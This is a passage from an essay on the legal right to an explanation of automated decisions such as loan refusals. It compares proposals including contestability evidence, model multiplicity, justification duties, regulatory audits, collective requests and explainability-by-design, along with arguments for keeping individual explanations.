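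Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would give her a better case. One kind shows that the bank used wrong data about her, such as a court record belonging to someone with the same name. She should be able to enter the correct data and see whether the model accepts her. If it does, the bank can hardly uphold the refusal without admitting that it doubts its own model.

She could also supply relevant facts that were not in the model's data. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might produce earlier drafts. A person must be able to weigh this new evidence, because the model has no input for it.

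The most unusual proposal is to tell her whether equally good models disagree about her. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers they start from. Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way with different choices, and 70 refuse her while 30 accept her. If the right decision is to accept her, 70 of the models are wrong. If the right decision is to refuse her, 30 are wrong. So a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her:

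chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that accept, share that refuse)

However, this does not mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. The bank's model refused her, as most of the others did, and it made no mistake if refusal is the right answer. A split like this is a good reason to have a person review her case, but on its own it is a rather weak reason to reverse the decision. The split would also support Rudin's argument, because a bank with many equally accurate models could choose the easiest one to explain.

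Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to such evidence. The CJEU's suggestion that companies could say how different data would have changed the result lends this some support, but the court did not require companies to let people query the model. The proposals would also be expensive, because a bank would have to train extra models and answer people who submit new evidence. Repeated queries might also reveal how the bank's model works. Freiesleben and colleagues respond that a company unable to support people who contest its decisions should perhaps not automate them.

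Their proofs assume that the company wants to decide correctly by its own standards. They acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial, and they leave aside challenges based on discrimination. An ordinary explanation can be more useful in those cases. If a lender's letter shows that the lender counted an applicant's neighbourhood against her, she may have grounds for a complaint even if the neighbourhood does predict defaults.

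### Asking for a justification

Górski thinks lawyers have borrowed the wrong idea of explanation from software developers. Developers want to know how a model works so they can improve it. Customers find weights and formulas hard to use, and a company that sends them can appear to comply without helping anyone, which he calls "regulatory fiction".

He compares the company to a judge. A judge must set out the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them to the result, though nobody asks for a record of the judge's brain activity. A judge who relies on an expert cannot just write that the expert decided. In the same way, a bank should have to explain why a score justified refusing this applicant.

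This would be a clear improvement on a list of factors, and it would let applicants dispute the reasoning as well as the data. A bank that refused someone for moving house recently would have to argue that a recent move was a good reason to refuse. Górski's evidence is mostly about the weakness of the present approach. In earlier research he took part in, lawyers struggled with explanations that highlighted words in a document, because the lawyers were used to facts and arguments.

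A company can justify a decision convincingly without revealing what caused it. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write justifications, supported by a layer of expert rules, though he recognises that such models can invent facts. Veldanda's experiment suggests another danger, because the language models also justified the opposite decision when asked. A justification would be much more trustworthy if the bank also had to show that the facts cited affected the result.

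The content he endorses may not rule out standard answers either. He quotes European guidelines under which a company should explain which categories of data it uses, why they are relevant, how it builds a profile, why the profile matters and how it uses the profile for the decision. Apart from the last item, a company could write all of this once and send it to everyone.

### Audits, shared requests and design duties

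Some people, including Bordt and colleagues, would rely less on letters and have regulators test the models directly. An auditor who compares thousands of decisions can find discrimination that no single applicant could notice.

Audits can become empty procedures too. Waldman criticises the privacy assessments required of Facebook by a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency. The assessments relied on statements by the company's own officers, which Waldman says allowed Facebook to lie to the agency routinely. An audit of explanations would need to include running the model, and regulators would need the staff to do it.

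Collective requests are a cheaper way to check, since refused applicants can compare their letters. If 50 letters give recent credit enquiries as the reason and ten of the recipients made none, either the reason is false for those ten or the lender has wrong data about them. The Uber drivers' cases show what people can achieve with support from a union or campaign group. But refused applicants rarely know one another, and someone has to collect their letters and keep their financial details safe.

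Another approach is to require companies to plan for explanations when they build the system. Loredan, in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, derives such a duty from Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires companies to build data protection into their systems from the start. Before using the system on people, the company would describe it, including its data, its most important factors and any thresholds. After a decision, the company would explain which features contributed most to the person's result.

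This addresses the largest cost in the invented table, because employees don't have to reconstruct reasons later if the system saves them as it decides. But the duty is vague. Waldman names privacy by design as one of the requirements so unclear that companies can largely define them for themselves. A company might buy explanation software, record the purchase as proof of compliance and keep sending the same letters. A regulator could prevent this by asking for a sample of finished letters instead of a description of the software.

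*Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State* raises an objection that applies to most of these remedies. It accepts that procedural safeguards are useful but warns that they can make excessive power look legitimate and distract from bigger problems. For example, an employer could explain and audit its monitoring of workers perfectly without addressing the more important question of whether it should monitor them so closely.

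### What would be lost without individual explanations

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues in *Binary Governance* (2019) that individual rights and oversight of whole systems should support each other. Oversight can uncover problems that individuals would miss. Individual rights can help correct errors, but she also values them because they respect people's dignity and make companies justify their decisions. On her view, audits therefore could not fully replace letters.

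In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on people's need to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them, which she calls informed self-advocacy. This requires understanding the rules well enough to plan around them and to hold somebody responsible when the institution treats them badly. An applicant who does not know why banks refuse her can do neither, even if a regulator has certified that the banks' models are fair.

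This argument does not depend on many people asking for explanations. Wulf and Seizov found that few British people had tried to find out how companies processed their data. Most people may not care, but they may also not need an explanation until a bank refuses them a loan, much as people rarely need the right to a fair trial. The low numbers are a better argument against relying on individuals to police companies, and Kaminski does not propose that.

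Vredenburgh's argument also sets a higher standard than most companies now meet. A template doesn't help applicants advocate for themselves, and a false reason harms their efforts because they will plan around the wrong rule. Anyone who defends the right to an explanation on this ground has to care whether the explanation is faithful to how the decision was made, which again requires simpler models or outside checks.

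Audits also miss some errors that an individual can spot immediately. Suppose an auditor finds that a lender's model is accurate for 95% of applicants and treats men and women alike. The lender refused one of the other 5% because her file wrongly lists her neighbour's debt. The auditor sees a refusal that follows from the debt on her file and has no reason to look further. If the lender told the applicant that the debt was the reason, she would know it was not hers.
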